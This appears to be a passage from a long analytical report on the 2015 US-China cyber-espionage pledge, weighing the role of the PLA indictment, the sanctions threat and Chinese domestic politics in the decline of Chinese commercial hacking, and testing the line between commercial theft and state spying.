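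If the officials were right, exposure had some effect on the PLA before anyone threatened sanctions. But it did not persuade Beijing to negotiate. For most of the sixteen months between the charges and the pledge, Beijing gave the indictment as its reason for refusing formal talks. Hickton and Carlin both trace the agreement back to the case, but they were judging their own work. The indictment probably helped indirectly, by making later threats more credible. The Post reported that officials were drawing up the sanctions list partly from evidence the Justice Department had gathered for further prosecutions.

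### Goldsmith's objection

Goldsmith did not see why any of this would be enough. By American estimates, China's commercial thefts were worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The United States had answered with an indictment that had not led to a trial and sanctions that it had not imposed, which even at their worst "would impose only a tiny cost compared to China's gains". He acknowledged that there might be secret threats or concessions but saw no public sign of any.

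One weakness of his comparison is that the large figures estimate American losses, not Chinese gains. Harold and colleagues think Beijing may have found the thefts disappointing, since "it takes more than stealing a good cookbook" to become a great chef. The stolen emails and cost data described in the indictment give that idea some support. If the thefts were worth less to China than Americans believed, giving them up was a good trade for Beijing.

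The threatened sanctions would also have done more harm than Goldsmith allowed, at least to the companies concerned. Losing access to international banks would be a disaster for a multinational, and many of the firms on the reported list were state-owned. Chinese share prices had also fallen sharply that summer despite official attempts to support them, and China depended more on exports to the United States than the United States did on exports to China. Harold and colleagues think these worries may have made Beijing feel vulnerable. Still, sanctions on five companies, or even on 25, would have done little harm to an economy of China's size. Goldsmith would have been right to be puzzled if China had really been giving up thefts worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

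Beijing was probably giving up much less than the whole value of commercial espionage. Goldsmith himself had called the pledge full of loopholes, and a modest threat can be enough to secure a promise like that. Refusing would have brought sanctions and a spoiled visit within weeks, whereas if Xi agreed, China would lose only the benefit of whatever hacking it actually stopped.

Harold and colleagues also suggest that the agreement might change little, and they add that Beijing lost no face by making it. Glaser and Vitello report, however, that some Chinese analysts privately criticised Xi for accepting the American distinction between commercial theft and ordinary spying.

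### What Xi wanted for himself

A fight over hacking would have spoiled Xi's state visit, which included a 21-gun salute and a formal dinner at the White House. Afterwards a commentary in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, said the trip had gone "better than expected". Statements made before the crisis also suggest that Beijing cared more about smooth relations than about the right to hack companies. In May 2015 a senior figure in Beijing told Harold and colleagues that China would not let a single issue obstruct the broader relationship. Other interviewees saw talks on cybersecurity mainly as a way to soothe the Americans. These interviews deserve particular weight because they come from the Chinese side and predate the threat of sanctions.

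Xi may also have had domestic reasons to restrain the hackers. Experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times thought he wanted to stop military officers from using state hacking teams to enrich themselves and their friends, and to bring the teams under tighter central control. Harold and colleagues compare the pledge to an earlier climate deal with Obama, which gave Beijing more authority to press provincial governments about pollution. The cyber pledge could similarly have given Beijing more authority over officers who profited from hacking. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Quick Reactions to the U.S.-China Cybersecurity Agreement*, written just after the talks, predicted that Beijing would present any crackdown as part of its anti-corruption campaign, which would keep it from appearing to yield to Washington.

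*A New Old Threat* (Segal and Laskai, 2018) suggests, more cynically, that China may already have been planning to move its spying from the PLA's noisy hackers to the more skilled ones at the MSS. If so, the pledge saved Xi's visit and earned Beijing diplomatic credit for a reorganisation it wanted anyway. The paper offers this, with hindsight, as one of two possible explanations for the later return of Chinese hacking.

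American pressure is still part of the explanation under either version. Plans to reorganise the army would explain why the promise required little of Xi, but not why he sent a Politburo member to Washington at short notice and let his officials bargain until three in the morning. The threat of sanctions and the approaching visit explain those decisions better. There is also no sign that the Americans conceded anything in return, apart from dropping the sanctions. Goldsmith wondered the day after the announcement whether they had agreed to stop undermining China's internet censorship, but Harold and colleagues found no evidence of such a trade.

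### The sanctions that never came

The Council on Foreign Relations piece called the deal "masterful diplomacy" but predicted that the United States would sanction Chinese companies anyway. The administration never imposed the sanctions it had prepared, so companies that had already profited from stolen files kept their gains. Three years later, Segal and Laskai were still urging Washington to use the sanctions order against such companies.

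Obama did not impose the sanctions after Xi agreed, as one would expect if the threat had worked. Imposing them anyway would have taught Beijing that giving way gained it nothing. A successful bluff would have looked the same from outside, but there are good reasons to think that this threat was serious. Obama had signed the order authorizing sanctions months earlier, several agencies were choosing targets, and officials who had argued for caution had been persuaded. Some officials still feared that China would retaliate against American companies, and nobody can know whether Obama would have gone ahead so close to Xi's visit, but in September it was enough that Beijing thought he might.

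Rubrik, the company behind Nicole Perlroth's 2025 podcast series *To Catch a Thief*, concludes from the 2015 agreement that diplomacy combined with credible threats can get results even from China. That is a fair account of how Washington obtained Beijing's promise. But Washington shelved the sanctions in return for the promise alone, before it could have seen any effect on the hacking.

After the summit, the few Chinese contacts whom Harold and colleagues consulted seemed to think that the agreement had given China some breathing space. In their view, Washington could not fairly accuse China of breaking its word until it found a theft that had begun after 25 September. That could take a long time, since the typical breach then went unnoticed for nearly seven months. Xi's state visit was also over, so if China cheated, the United States would have to make a new threat without the visit as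 leverage.

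## Can stealing for companies be told apart from spying for the state?

To accuse China of breaking the 2015 pledge, Washington had to show that a new theft from an American company was meant to help other companies. American officials had drawn the distinction between stealing for companies and spying for the state years earlier, and it restricts their own spies less than it first appears to.

### The American rule

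James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, stated the rule in September 2013, after Snowden's documents suggested that the NSA had spied on Swiss banks and on Petrobras, the Brazilian oil company. *Reflections on U.S. Economic Espionage, Post-Snowden* (Goldsmith 2013) quotes his statement at length. Clapper acknowledged that American agencies collect economic and financial information, for example to get early warning of a financial crisis. But he said they do not steal foreign companies' trade secrets "on behalf of" American companies, or pass intelligence to American companies, to make them more competitive or profitable.

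That sentence leaves wide loopholes, as *The Precise (and Narrow) Limits On U.S. Economic Espionage* (Goldsmith, 2015) points out. American agencies may spy on foreign governments' economic plans. They may also steal trade secrets from foreign firms, as long as they don't do so for American firms. On a strict reading, they could even give the secrets to an American firm for some purpose other than helping it compete. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, said in 2000 that the United States spied on foreign corporations to catch sanctions-breaking and bribery and to watch technologies with military uses. Exposing a competitor's bribes can win a contract for an American bidder. Goldsmith cites a 1996 report in which the NSA valued its contribution to American industry as a whole at tens of billions of dollars over several years.

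President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14086 (2022), which governs American signals intelligence, includes a version of the rule. It bars agencies from collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies and business sectors a competitive advantage, but allows them to collect the same secrets to protect the national security of the United States or its allies.

The rule also requires Americans to tolerate some very damaging espionage against them. In the summer of 2015, Clapper named China as the leading suspect in the OPM breach. "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did," he said, according to NPR's *In Data Breach, Reluctance to Point the Finger at China* (2015), and added that American agencies would not have hesitated "for a minute" given the same chance. Harold and colleagues point out that a government that wants this distinction must also accept other painful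 intrusions, such as the one into Lockheed Martin's F-35 fighter programme.

### Why treat companies differently?

One reason to separate the two is that a ban on stealing for companies might hold, while a ban on all espionage would fail because every major government spies for its security and none is likely to stop. Another is that companies have less incentive to invest in work that competitors can steal before it reaches the market. Peter Swire, quoted in FPF's *Peter Swire on Economic Espionage*, argues that companies rely on secrecy while they prepare a product, and that many of their inventions later become published patents.

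In *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions*, Kao and Tadepalli (2025) tracked American firms after publicly disclosed incidents of espionage against them from 1995 to 2024. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by roughly 40 percent within five years. Firms that spies had targeted unsuccessfully showed no such decline, which suggests that the thefts themselves did the harm. The incidents that become public may be unusually serious, so the typical loss could be smaller. But if the finding is even roughly right, governments have a good reason to single out theft that ends up helping a competitor, because a company loses more sales when a rival has its designs than when a foreign navy does.

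The United States also has little use for theft on behalf of companies, which it agreed to forgo. Harold and colleagues note that giving stolen secrets to one American corporation and not another would be incompatible with how Washington treats private companies. Goldsmith believed Clapper's denial partly because he could not see how officials would choose which firm to help. But he observed that most of the world had little reason to believe such a denial from an American intelligence chief.

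### A rule that suits the country that wrote it

China could reply to the 2014 indictment of five PLA officers that the United States also spied on companies. In the same week, the New York Times described American spying on Petrobras, the Chinese companies Huawei and China Telecom, the Hong Kong undersea cable operator Pacnet, and the European Union's antitrust commissioner. Goldsmith (2014), in *The U.S. Corporate Theft Principle*, summarises American officials' defence that the NSA could not spy on Airbus and give the results to Boeing, but could spy on European or Asian trade negotiators to help American negotiators and, through them, American industries. Goldsmith adds that the NSA could also spy on Airbus to prepare for a trade negotiation.

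Some thefts in the indictment, such as that of the United Steelworkers' emails about trade strategy, were uncomfortably similar. Goldsmith set those charges aside and assumed, for the sake of argument, that Washington followed its own rule. On that assumption, he thought "hypocrisy" was the wrong word for the American position. He was more troubled that nobody in Washington had answered the Chinese complaint that the rule was self-serving.

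The rule against stealing for companies plainly favors the United States. Woolsey explained in 2000 that American companies mostly led the world in technology and had no need to steal it, so the United States gave up little in exchange for a great deal of protection. Goldsmith adds that the United States was less scrupulous about other people's inventions when it was poorer. The rule also assumes a clear separation between government and business, which Harold and colleagues think describes the American system much better than the Chinese one.

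The rule against stealing for companies may still be a good one despite these problems. Swire's argument about investment applies equally to Chinese inventors, and it should appeal more to Beijing as Chinese companies acquire more secrets worth stealing. But Goldsmith said in 2014 that he had never seen Washington make a case for the rule that would convince anyone abroad.

### What the law adds

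International law gives no basis for treating the two differently. Goldsmith notes that it has traditionally left espionage alone, whether the targets are governments or companies. The Diplomat's *What US Experts Get Wrong About Economic Espionage* (2015), published just after the pledge, insists that no international legal norm forbids economic cyber espionage that only collects information. It also criticises commentators who had wrongly described the pledge as a ban on gathering economic intelligence.

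Trade law is the most promising alternative. China has signed the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property (TRIPS), which Harold and colleagues read as forbidding countries to steal intellectual property. They think the agreement is less clear about whether a country may profit from stolen business information, such as prices and negotiating plans. The hackers in the 2014 indictment mostly took information of this kind. Goldsmith thought all the arguments he had seen from international economic law were weak.

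Washington could have sought wider backing for the rule but did not propose it to the UN expert group that reported in July 2015. Gary Brown and Christopher Yung, professors at Marine Corps University, suggest in The Diplomat's *Evaluating the US-China Cybersecurity Agreement, Part 1* that Washington probably expected China and Russia to block it.

American criminal law draws the line elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) explains that stealing a trade secret is a federal crime when the intended beneficiary is a foreign power, with no exception for a foreign power that wants it for defence. The computer-crime statute that prosecutors used against the PLA officers would also have applied if the officers had hacked the Pentagon. Swire is right that industrial espionage is a crime, but this does little to distinguish it from spying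 for the state, because nearly all foreign hacking, including the NSA's, is a crime in the victim's country.

Rascoff (2015), in *Norm Against Economic Espionage*, is more hopeful about rules that don't come from law. He argues that intelligence agencies can develop law-like restraints without outsiders imposing them. That may explain why American agencies kept to Clapper's rule, if they did, but it gives no reason to expect the same of the PLA or the MSS.

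### Did Xi accept the distinction?

Chinese officials had denied the hacking and had also resisted the distinction on principle. According to Brown and Yung, China had held that anything that strengthens its economy ultimately serves national security. On that view, stealing a turbine design for a manufacturer is national-security espionage, and there is no separate category of commercial espionage to ban.

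Opinion in Beijing varied. In May 2015, Harold and colleagues explained to Chinese officials and experts the American view that stealing for companies is worse than spying for national security. Most did not contest it, and a couple seemed to agree. One senior figure rejected it completely and said that spying for national security was the less desirable of the two. The only person who flatly denied that China stole for economic gain was also the most inclined to agree that such theft was worse.

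Burke claims that no Chinese leader had recognised the distinction before the pledge. The text that Xi accepted does recognise it, but Burke gives Xi too much credit for what he said. Chinese leaders were already condemning commercial theft. In June 2015 Wang Yi, the foreign minister, told foreign journalists that his government opposed "any hacking activities or the theft of commercial secrets", and called this settled policy. His statement condemned both kinds of hacking without distinguishing between them.

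Xi's spoken promises in September did not distinguish stealing for companies from spying for the state. Because he denied that China hacked anyone, he could hardly have called some hacking acceptable. The distinction appears only in the agreement's written text. Burke calls the acceptance of security espionage tacit and notes that neither president explained where one kind of hacking ended and the other began. Xi therefore accepted wording that depends on the American distinction, but whether he accepted the reasoning behind it is unknown.

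### Where the line blurs

FireEye found that it could usually recognise traditional espionage from the choice of target and the data taken. But when the data concerned technology with both civilian and military uses, as much modern technology has, FireEye could not tell commercial theft from espionage without seeing how the thieves used the data. Between August 2015 and March 2016, for example, it watched a suspected Chinese group collect data on navigation software inside an American technology company, apparently to steal it. Such software can guide a delivery van or a missile. Threat-intelligence firms almost never see how stolen data is used, because they can't follow the files after they leave a customer's network.

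Theft of purely civilian secrets can be just as hard to label as commercial or state spying. Brown and Yung give the examples of a stolen medical technique, which may also improve care for wounded soldiers, and a stolen method of producing energy, which may reduce a country's dependence on imports.

State-owned companies cause a different problem. If government hackers give a stolen design to a state-owned shipbuilder, the government is the thief, the company's owner and perhaps its main customer. The pledge bans theft to benefit "companies or commercial sectors" and makes no exception for state-owned ones. But officials can still say that they were serving the state and that the shipbuilder's gain was incidental.

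Stealing for companies is harder to tell apart from spying for the state because the two governments mean different things by "national security". Harold and colleagues cite a Chinese intrusion into the New York Times after one of its reporters wrote about the wealth of Prime Minister Wen Jiabao's family. Beijing treats damage to the ruling party's reputation as a threat to the state, while Washington does not accept that newspaper reporting can be such a threat.

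On economics, though, American thinking has moved closer to the old Chinese position. Burke observes that the first Trump administration began to conflate economic security with national security, which gave China another justification for stealing. A 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks welcomes the latest US National Security Strategy for treating economic security as fundamental to national security, and complains that the government cannot reasonably share its intelligence with the companies that most need it. ITIF, a Washington think tank, goes further in *Mobilizing for Techno-Economic War, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a country's power now depends on its relative strength in industries such as semiconductors, machine tools, AI and aerospace, and that China's gains in them are mostly America's losses. ITIF's summary of that report's proposals, *Slowing China's Advance* (2026), suggests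 giving American companies government intelligence on foreign commercial actors, and acknowledges that this would break with a "long-established consensus".

Anyone who accepts ITIF's account of power will find it hard to explain why a Chinese official who steals a chip design is not protecting national security. However, a think tank's proposal is not government policy, and warning a company about a dishonest supplier is very different from giving it a competitor's blueprints.

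### Four thefts under the 2015 wording

Whether the pledge covers each case below depends on two of its terms: whether the stolen material is business information, and whether the government meant to give companies or commercial sectors an advantage. The hackers in each case are assumed to be the government's own.

| Stolen material | Business information? | Likely purpose | Under the pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
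| A solar firm's pricing files | Yes | Helping its competitors | Banned |
| Military aircraft designs | Yes | Equipping an air force | Allowed |
| Government personnel records | No | Finding officials to recruit or blackmail | Allowed |
| A chipmaker's process data | Yes | Commercial, military or both | Undecidable from outside |

The personnel records are the easiest case because they are not business information. The pledge does not cover their theft, whatever the thief's motive.

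The solar files are nearly as clear a case. A competitor could use a firm's costs and cash flow to work out how low to price its own panels and how long the firm could survive a price war. An army has no obvious use for such figures. China's best defence would be that its trade ministry wanted the files to fight a tariff case, much as American agencies spy to help US trade negotiators. That might have worked against Clapper's rule, which mentions only companies, but the pledge also mentions "commercial sectors", and protecting a whole industry's exports looks very much like giving a commercial sector an advantage. The pledge would also cover the United States stealing a Chinese firm's price files to help American manufacturers.

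Aircraft designs are also business information, since they belong to the company that drew them up, so whether stealing them breaks the pledge depends on intent. A government that steals them to equip its air force does not break it. A manufacturer has to receive the designs to build the aircraft and, as Brown and Yung point out, will presumably make a profit. That profit alone should not make the theft commercial, or the permission to spy for defence would be worthless. The theft would break the pledge if officials wanted the designs for an airliner or to win export orders. Export orders are a real possibility, since ITIF counts 44 countries that buy Chinese arms. With a military transport such as Boeing's C-17, the aircraft in the Su Bin case, an outsider would probably have to presume a military purpose.

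The pledge works least well for the theft of a chipmaker's process data, meaning the settings and steps a factory uses to turn silicon into working chips. FireEye reported that Chinese groups had stolen data from semiconductor firms as recently as July 2015. The same production methods can supply chips for phones and missiles, often from one factory. If officials wanted both a secure supply of military chips and a manufacturer that could beat its foreign competitors, the natural reading is that the pledge bans the theft, because it does not say that helping companies must be the only aim, or even the main one. If they cared only about the military supply and merely foresaw that the factory would also win civilian customers, the theft is arguably allowed, because foreseeing an advantage is different from intending it.

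Stealing for companies and spying for the state look the same to the victim. In both cases, the same hackers take the same files, and the same factory may end up using them. Only the orders behind the theft would show which it was, and a government is unlikely to publish them.

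## How far did Chinese commercial hacking fall, and what caused it?

In June 2016, nine months after the pledge, FireEye published the first detailed study of whether Chinese hackers had changed their behaviour. The number of intrusions it detected had fallen by about 90%. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and most of it happened before Xi arrived in Washington. The pledge can therefore account for only a small part of the decline.

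### What FireEye counted

FireEye examined 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or otherwise serving Chinese state interests. Its evidence came from break-ins that Mandiant had investigated, networks that FireEye monitored for clients, and threat data that its security products collected. Between February 2013 and May 2016 it found 262 network compromises by these groups. American organisations suffered 182 of them. The other 80 were spread over 25 countries, with Britain and Japan at the top of the list. (One victim was a Chinese conglomerate.)

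FireEye charted the compromises by month, and the figures people cite come from those who read the chart or spoke to the company's analysts. In the table below, the figures for September 2013 and September 2015 come from MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* (2016), those for April 2014 and May 2016 from FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, and the other two from a Washington Post article that China Digital Times excerpts.

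| Month | Active compromises |
|---|---|
| February 2013 | More than 60 |
| September 2013 | Just over 70 |
| April 2014 | More than 70 |
| Start of September 2015 | About 10 |
| April 2016 | "A handful" |
| May 2016 | Fewer than 5 |

"Active" compromises are intrusions in progress that month, whenever they began. With 262 compromises in 40 months, at most six or seven started in an average month, so a count of 70 must include many older ones. Press reports of 70 attacks a month are therefore misleading. The count can fall because hackers start fewer intrusions, because they leave, or because victims remove them. The counts for the last few months are probably too low, since discovery often took months and FireEye could not count undiscovered intrusions.

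*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters story published by Fortune, reported the study's best-known figure, a 90 percent drop in breaches by China-based groups over the previous two years. Fifteen of those 24 months came before the pledge. The figure is also at best a rough measure of how far commercial theft fell, because it covers every kind of intrusion, into public bodies as well as companies, and FireEye did not count commercial espionage separately or estimate how much data the hackers took.

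Some accounts compare numbers of hacking groups instead of intrusions. Washington Examiner's *State Department emphasizes ‘ongoing’ Chinese espionage* described a fall from 72 hacking entities to 13. But FireEye's study covered 72 groups in total, and 13 is how many it caught breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Other Chinese groups were active in Russia and the Asia-Pacific region during those months. Will Glass, a FireEye analyst, gave FCW a better baseline of about 60 to 70 groups tracked in 2013.

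The Chinese foreign ministry responded to the study by saying that China opposes and cracks down on commercial cyber espionage "in all forms" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2016).

### The groups that carried on

The 13 groups were still interested in the industries Chinese hackers had targeted before. In April and May 2016, three of them broke into four companies that make semiconductors or the chemicals used to make them. One of these groups had broken into another semiconductor firm in 2012 and targeted a key researcher's computer. A different group spent April and May inside an American high-tech corporation, where it moved from machine to machine, collected login details and installed backdoors. In March, hackers left a backdoor in an American healthcare organisation.

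One group first broke into an American software company in December 2012. It returned in 2014 to package data on navigation projects, and again in early 2016, when it looked at files from the same project but took nothing.

FireEye described ten such episodes from the months around and after the pledge. The hackers often stole login details, and in two cases they gathered files, apparently to send them out. In one, a group collected the navigation software data inside an American technology company. In the other, hackers gathered files at a European consulting company about technology used in American military projects. FireEye did not report seeing business files leave the network after the pledge in any of the ten episodes. FireEye's director of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, told Hackett (2016), in *Data Sheet*, that the company was still seeing break-ins but not "data theft at such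 a volume as before".

This record is compatible with the pledge, which bans theft but not break-ins. Galante also told Reuters that two of the American firms hacked in 2016 had government contracts, so the intruders may have been looking for military information, which the pledge allows them to take. The semiconductor cases are harder to explain that way. Hackers can also use a backdoor to steal something later, and FireEye's business was to remove them before they could.

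### What other security firms saw

CrowdStrike, a rival threat-intelligence firm, had been much gloomier in October 2015, when it announced that hackers associated with the Chinese government had tried to hack seven of its American customers since the pledge. The attempts began on 26 September, the day after the two presidents spoke. Carrier Management (2015) reported that five of the targets were technology companies and two were pharmaceutical firms. Fortune (2015) counted 11 attempts on CrowdStrike's timeline, all of which the firm's software blocked.

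CrowdStrike inferred a commercial motive from the choice of victims, since their secrets seemed more useful to competitors than to a government. emptywheel (2015), a national-security blog, objected that this did not prove economic espionage. The objection is sound because the software had stopped the intruders before anyone could see which files they wanted or who would have received them. Three weeks was also a short time to judge a promise that officials had to pass on to hackers across several agencies. Still, the attempts show that the pledge did not immediately stop hackers from trying to break into companies with valuable civilian secrets.

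In June 2016 Adam Meyers, a vice-president at CrowdStrike, told Reuters that Chinese state-backed hackers were spying more outside the United States, on the Russian and Ukrainian armed forces, Indian political groups and Mongolia's mining industry. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, had seen a group called Mirage stop attacking American energy companies and turn to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. Segal's *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later* cites a Kaspersky finding that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

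Oren Falkowitz, a former NSA analyst who ran another security company, told the Christian Science Monitor that FireEye's sample was too small to establish a rise or a fall (*Are China's hackers shying away from US targets?*). A drop from more than 70 to fewer than five is far too large to be chance, but FireEye saw only what happened to its own customers, who may not have been representative.

FireEye sold protection against these hackers, so it had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. In August 2016 it announced that it would lay off about a tenth of its staff, and its executives blamed the drop in Chinese activity, according to MIT Technology Review. Executives explaining job cuts have a reason to blame outside causes, but this explanation matched FireEye's own data and what CrowdStrike and Kaspersky were seeing.

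### What American officials said

Officials also had secret sources, yet they contradicted one another for more than a year. A few days after the pledge, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, told senators that his agencies would have to show policymakers "what behavior changes as a result of this agreement" (CyberScoop, *Clapper not optimistic on China cyber deal*).

In November 2015 Bill Evanina, the head of US counterintelligence, said he had seen "no indication" from the private sector "that anything has changed", according to a Reuters report carried by Asia Times. He listed targets including glass insulation, medical scanners, wind and solar power and fracking, but the United States was not ready to attribute the activity to the Chinese government, according to Washington Examiner's *Chinese hacking continues unabated, intel chief says*. Later that month, officials told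 the Washington Post that the PLA had cut back its commercial hacking after the indictment and had "not substantially reengaged" since, according to Roll Call's *Chinese Military Reduced American Hacks American After Indictments* (2015).

Both accounts could be accurate. Evanina was saying that little had changed since September 2015, while the Post's sources were comparing the PLA's activity with its level in early 2014. On FireEye's chart, most of the decline came between those dates, so an official who looked only at the autumn of 2015 would have seen little change.

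Michael Rogers, the NSA director, gave a similarly mixed account the following April. In written testimony published by the Senate Armed Services Committee (2016), he repeated his warning from March that hackers in China were still exploiting American networks. At the hearing, he told senators that the "jury is still out" on whether China passed what it took from American companies to Chinese ones, according to *US military cyber head questions Beijing's spying activities* (2016). MIT Technology Review reports that he also testified that month that Chinese hacking had declined. These statements can all be true if China was hacking less but still hacking companies, and nobody knew what it did with the results.

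Official opinion then moved towards FireEye's. Sanger (2016) wrote in *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* that intelligence officials largely agreed with the study, and in July John Brennan, the head of the CIA, said that his colleagues were finding fewer attacks from China. The administration would not declare that China was complying. "We are still doing an assessment," a senior official told Reuters in June. In a short report that summer, the State Department called Chinese hacking "ongoing" and ranked Chinese hackers above those of other states for the volume and severity of their attacks in 2015. Because that ranking compared China with other countries, Chinese hacking could have fallen sharply and still ranked first.

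Clapper, Lettre and Rogers (2017) told the Senate in January 2017, in *Foreign Cyber Threats to the United States*, that Chinese activity had continued since the pledge "at reduced levels and without confirmation that stolen data was used for commercial gain". They attributed this finding to private-sector experts, so the intelligence agencies' most considered public statement relied, as far as they disclosed, on evidence from the same companies.

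### Did the indictment start the decline?

Publicity alone did not reduce the hacking. Mandiant published its APT1 report in February 2013, the first month of FireEye's series, when the count was a little over 60. By September it had risen above 70. If exposure by a private company had been enough to deter the hackers, the count should have fallen, although the Snowden disclosures that June may have eased some of the pressure.

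The indictment of May 2014 fits the timing much better. More than 70 compromises were active in April, the Justice Department charged the five officers on 19 May, and FireEye dated the decline from the middle of the year. If the charges contributed to the decline, the officers' own unit, Unit 61398, should have suffered most. Sanger reported that by June 2016 the unit appeared to be "largely out of business", with its hackers dispersed to other military, private and intelligence units. John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's national security work, said FireEye's findings had vindicated his strategy of publicly naming hackers.

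But the decline went far beyond one unit in Shanghai. FireEye had been tracking 60 to 70 groups, and most of their members had not been charged and had little prospect of being charged, so fear of prosecution cannot explain why so many of them stopped. Someone more senior probably decided that the hacking was no longer worth the trouble, and the Post's sources described a review by PLA leaders with Xi's approval.

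After reading FireEye's study, Goldsmith (2016) suggested in *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* that the indictment might have mattered in Beijing because it helped Xi. Xi wanted to stop officers from using state resources for their own ends, and the Americans had published evidence of who was doing it. Goldsmith described this as "less a story of 'coercion'" than of cooperation between rivals.

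One advantage of his account is that it does not assume Beijing feared a penalty that was never large. If he is right, hacking for officers' private gain should also have fallen while hacking that Xi wanted continued, and much of what FireEye saw after the pledge did have possible military uses. However, the same pattern would have appeared if Xi had cleaned up the army without American help.

### Was Xi cleaning up the army anyway?

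The PLA had a long history of doing business on the side. MIT Technology Review reports that it once had interests in an estimated 20,000 businesses, from pharmaceutical companies to brothels. President Jiang Zemin ordered the army to give up much of this business in 1998, according to *Three Scenarios for Understanding Changing PLA Activity in Cyberspace* (Mattis 2015). Officers who hacked for local companies or party officials were continuing the practice of working on the side, and Xi's anti-corruption campaign threatened them too.

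If much of the commercial hacking was private work, the campaign should have reduced it gradually. The PLA's hackers worked in units scattered across the country, and Mattis expected new limits to take time to spread, while nervous junior officers referred decisions to their superiors. FireEye's data broadly match this. Its count took more than a year to fall, and the company found no sign of a coordinated change. The hacking groups changed their methods at different times and for their own reasons.

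The start of the anti-corruption campaign fits the decline less well. Xi promised to go after both "tigers and flies", meaning senior and junior officials, in January 2013, but the hacking stayed at or near its peak for another 15 months. The campaign later reached the army's upper ranks, and in January 2015 the authorities were investigating 16 senior officers for offences that included selling promotions. Those investigations could have helped keep the numbers falling, but they came too late to start the decline.

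Private work also seems unlikely to explain everything Mandiant found, because APT1's campaign against 141 organisations was very large for a side job. Greg Austin, a specialist in Chinese cyber policy, gave MIT Technology Review another possible explanation. He said state hackers used to take data like a "vacuum cleaner" and sort it later, so a unit looking for solar technology with military uses would also take price lists. Once Beijing told them to be more selective, apparent commercial theft would fall even if nobody had renounced it. This may account for the price lists, but it is harder to believe that hackers took SolarWorld's correspondence with its lawyers by accident.

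The reorganisation of the PLA came later still. On 31 December 2015 Xi created the Strategic Support Force, which combined the PLA's space, cyber and electronic-warfare units. It reported directly to the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the armed forces. According to The Strategist, it absorbed parts of the signals-intelligence department, to which Unit 61398 had belonged, and the department responsible for electronic warfare and offensive cyber operations. The new service's purpose was to fight wars, and commercial hacking did not serve that purpose.

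A reorganisation on this scale should produce a quiet spell while units move and commanders change, then fewer and more skilful operations against military targets. Michael Oppenheim of FireEye thought it might have caused an "administrative lull". On 9 June 2016, before FireEye published, Costello told a congressional commission that intrusions would probably continue to become fewer and more sophisticated (*Chinese Intelligence Agencies*, 2016).

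But the count was already down to about ten in early September 2015, nearly four months before the new service was created and before Beijing had announced the wider reforms. The reorganisation can explain why hacking stayed low in 2016, but it cannot have caused most of the fall. FireEye points to earlier steps towards central control, including a leading group on internet security that Xi set up in February 2014 and a PLA research centre on cyber intelligence set up that June. These came at about the right time, but a committee and a research centre seem a weak reason for dozens of hacking groups to change their habits.

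James Lewis, the Washington cybersecurity specialist who had welcomed the pledge in 2015, came to think these domestic reasons mattered most. He told MIT Technology Review that China was living up to the agreement "because they're trying to modernize the PLA and reduce corruption". Michael Chertoff, a former US homeland security secretary, pointed to both American pressure and Chinese politics. He imagined that leaders had known about the freelance hacking and ignored it until it became embarrassing, then sent word to "cool the hot-rodding".

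### Did the threat of sanctions speed it up?

The sanctions threat can explain only the decline in 2015, since Obama did not sign the sanctions order until April of that year. Hacking fell further that summer, before Xi's visit. Reuters described this drop as the most dramatic part of the decline, and FireEye suspected that someone in China had arranged it to avoid bad publicity during the visit. Costello cites a news story from 19 September 2015, six days before the pledge, which reported that Chinese attacks on the United States might be slowing down.

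The Washington Post revealed the sanctions plan on 30 August, and Susan Rice took the warning to Beijing at about the same time. If MIT Technology Review read the chart correctly, the count was already close to ten by then, so the specific threat that brought Meng Jianzhu to Washington came too late to have caused most of the summer's drop. The sanctions order and the prospect of a state visit are better candidates, because Beijing had known about both for longer.

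The count stayed below ten through May 2016, which is evidence that the drop was more than a pause for Xi's visit. If Beijing had only wanted a quiet month for the trip, hacking should have picked up in October, once the visit was over and Washington had shelved the sanctions. Because some intrusions are discovered late, the count somewhat understates hacking in those months, but a return to 2014 levels would have been hard to miss.

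Kevin Mandia, who had just become FireEye's chief executive, credited his own company's 2013 report, the indictment and the sanctions threat, telling Reuters that "they all contributed to a positive result". The indictment fits the timing of the decline better than the other two.

### Did the MSS take over the work?

Another possibility is that Beijing moved commercial hacking from the PLA to the MSS. Mattis considered this the worst case and gave reasons why Xi might have preferred it. Security analysts thought the MSS was better at hiding its hacking than the PLA, and it had so far escaped the exposure that had embarrassed the PLA. It could also hire contractors whom Beijing could disown or arrest if a foreign government complained. Xi also had firm control of the ministry, having removed several of its vice-ministers.

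If hacking moved from the PLA to the MSS, PLA groups should have gone quiet while groups linked to the MSS became busier and targeted many of the same kinds of victims. There is some evidence of both. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *China bolsters state hacking powers*, CrowdStrike's annual report in February 2016 described a "mission shift" towards the MSS and the police ministry and concluded that China's intentions had not changed. Meyers said these agencies had been targeting foreign healthcare and technology firms to benefit the Chinese economy. Intelligence officials told Sanger much of the hacking had moved to agencies that could claim to be stealing national-security secrets.

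The most serious case became public a year after the pledge. Washington Times (2016) reported that an MSS group had taken 1.65 terabytes of proprietary data from a large American software company in an operation running from at least October 2015. The only public evidence for this is one unnamed defence official's account of a secret US Cyber Command report. The reported theft was about a quarter the size of APT1's largest known theft and far more serious than anything in FireEye's list for the same period. It would breach the pledge if the MSS meant the data for Chinese companies, but its size alone does not establish that.

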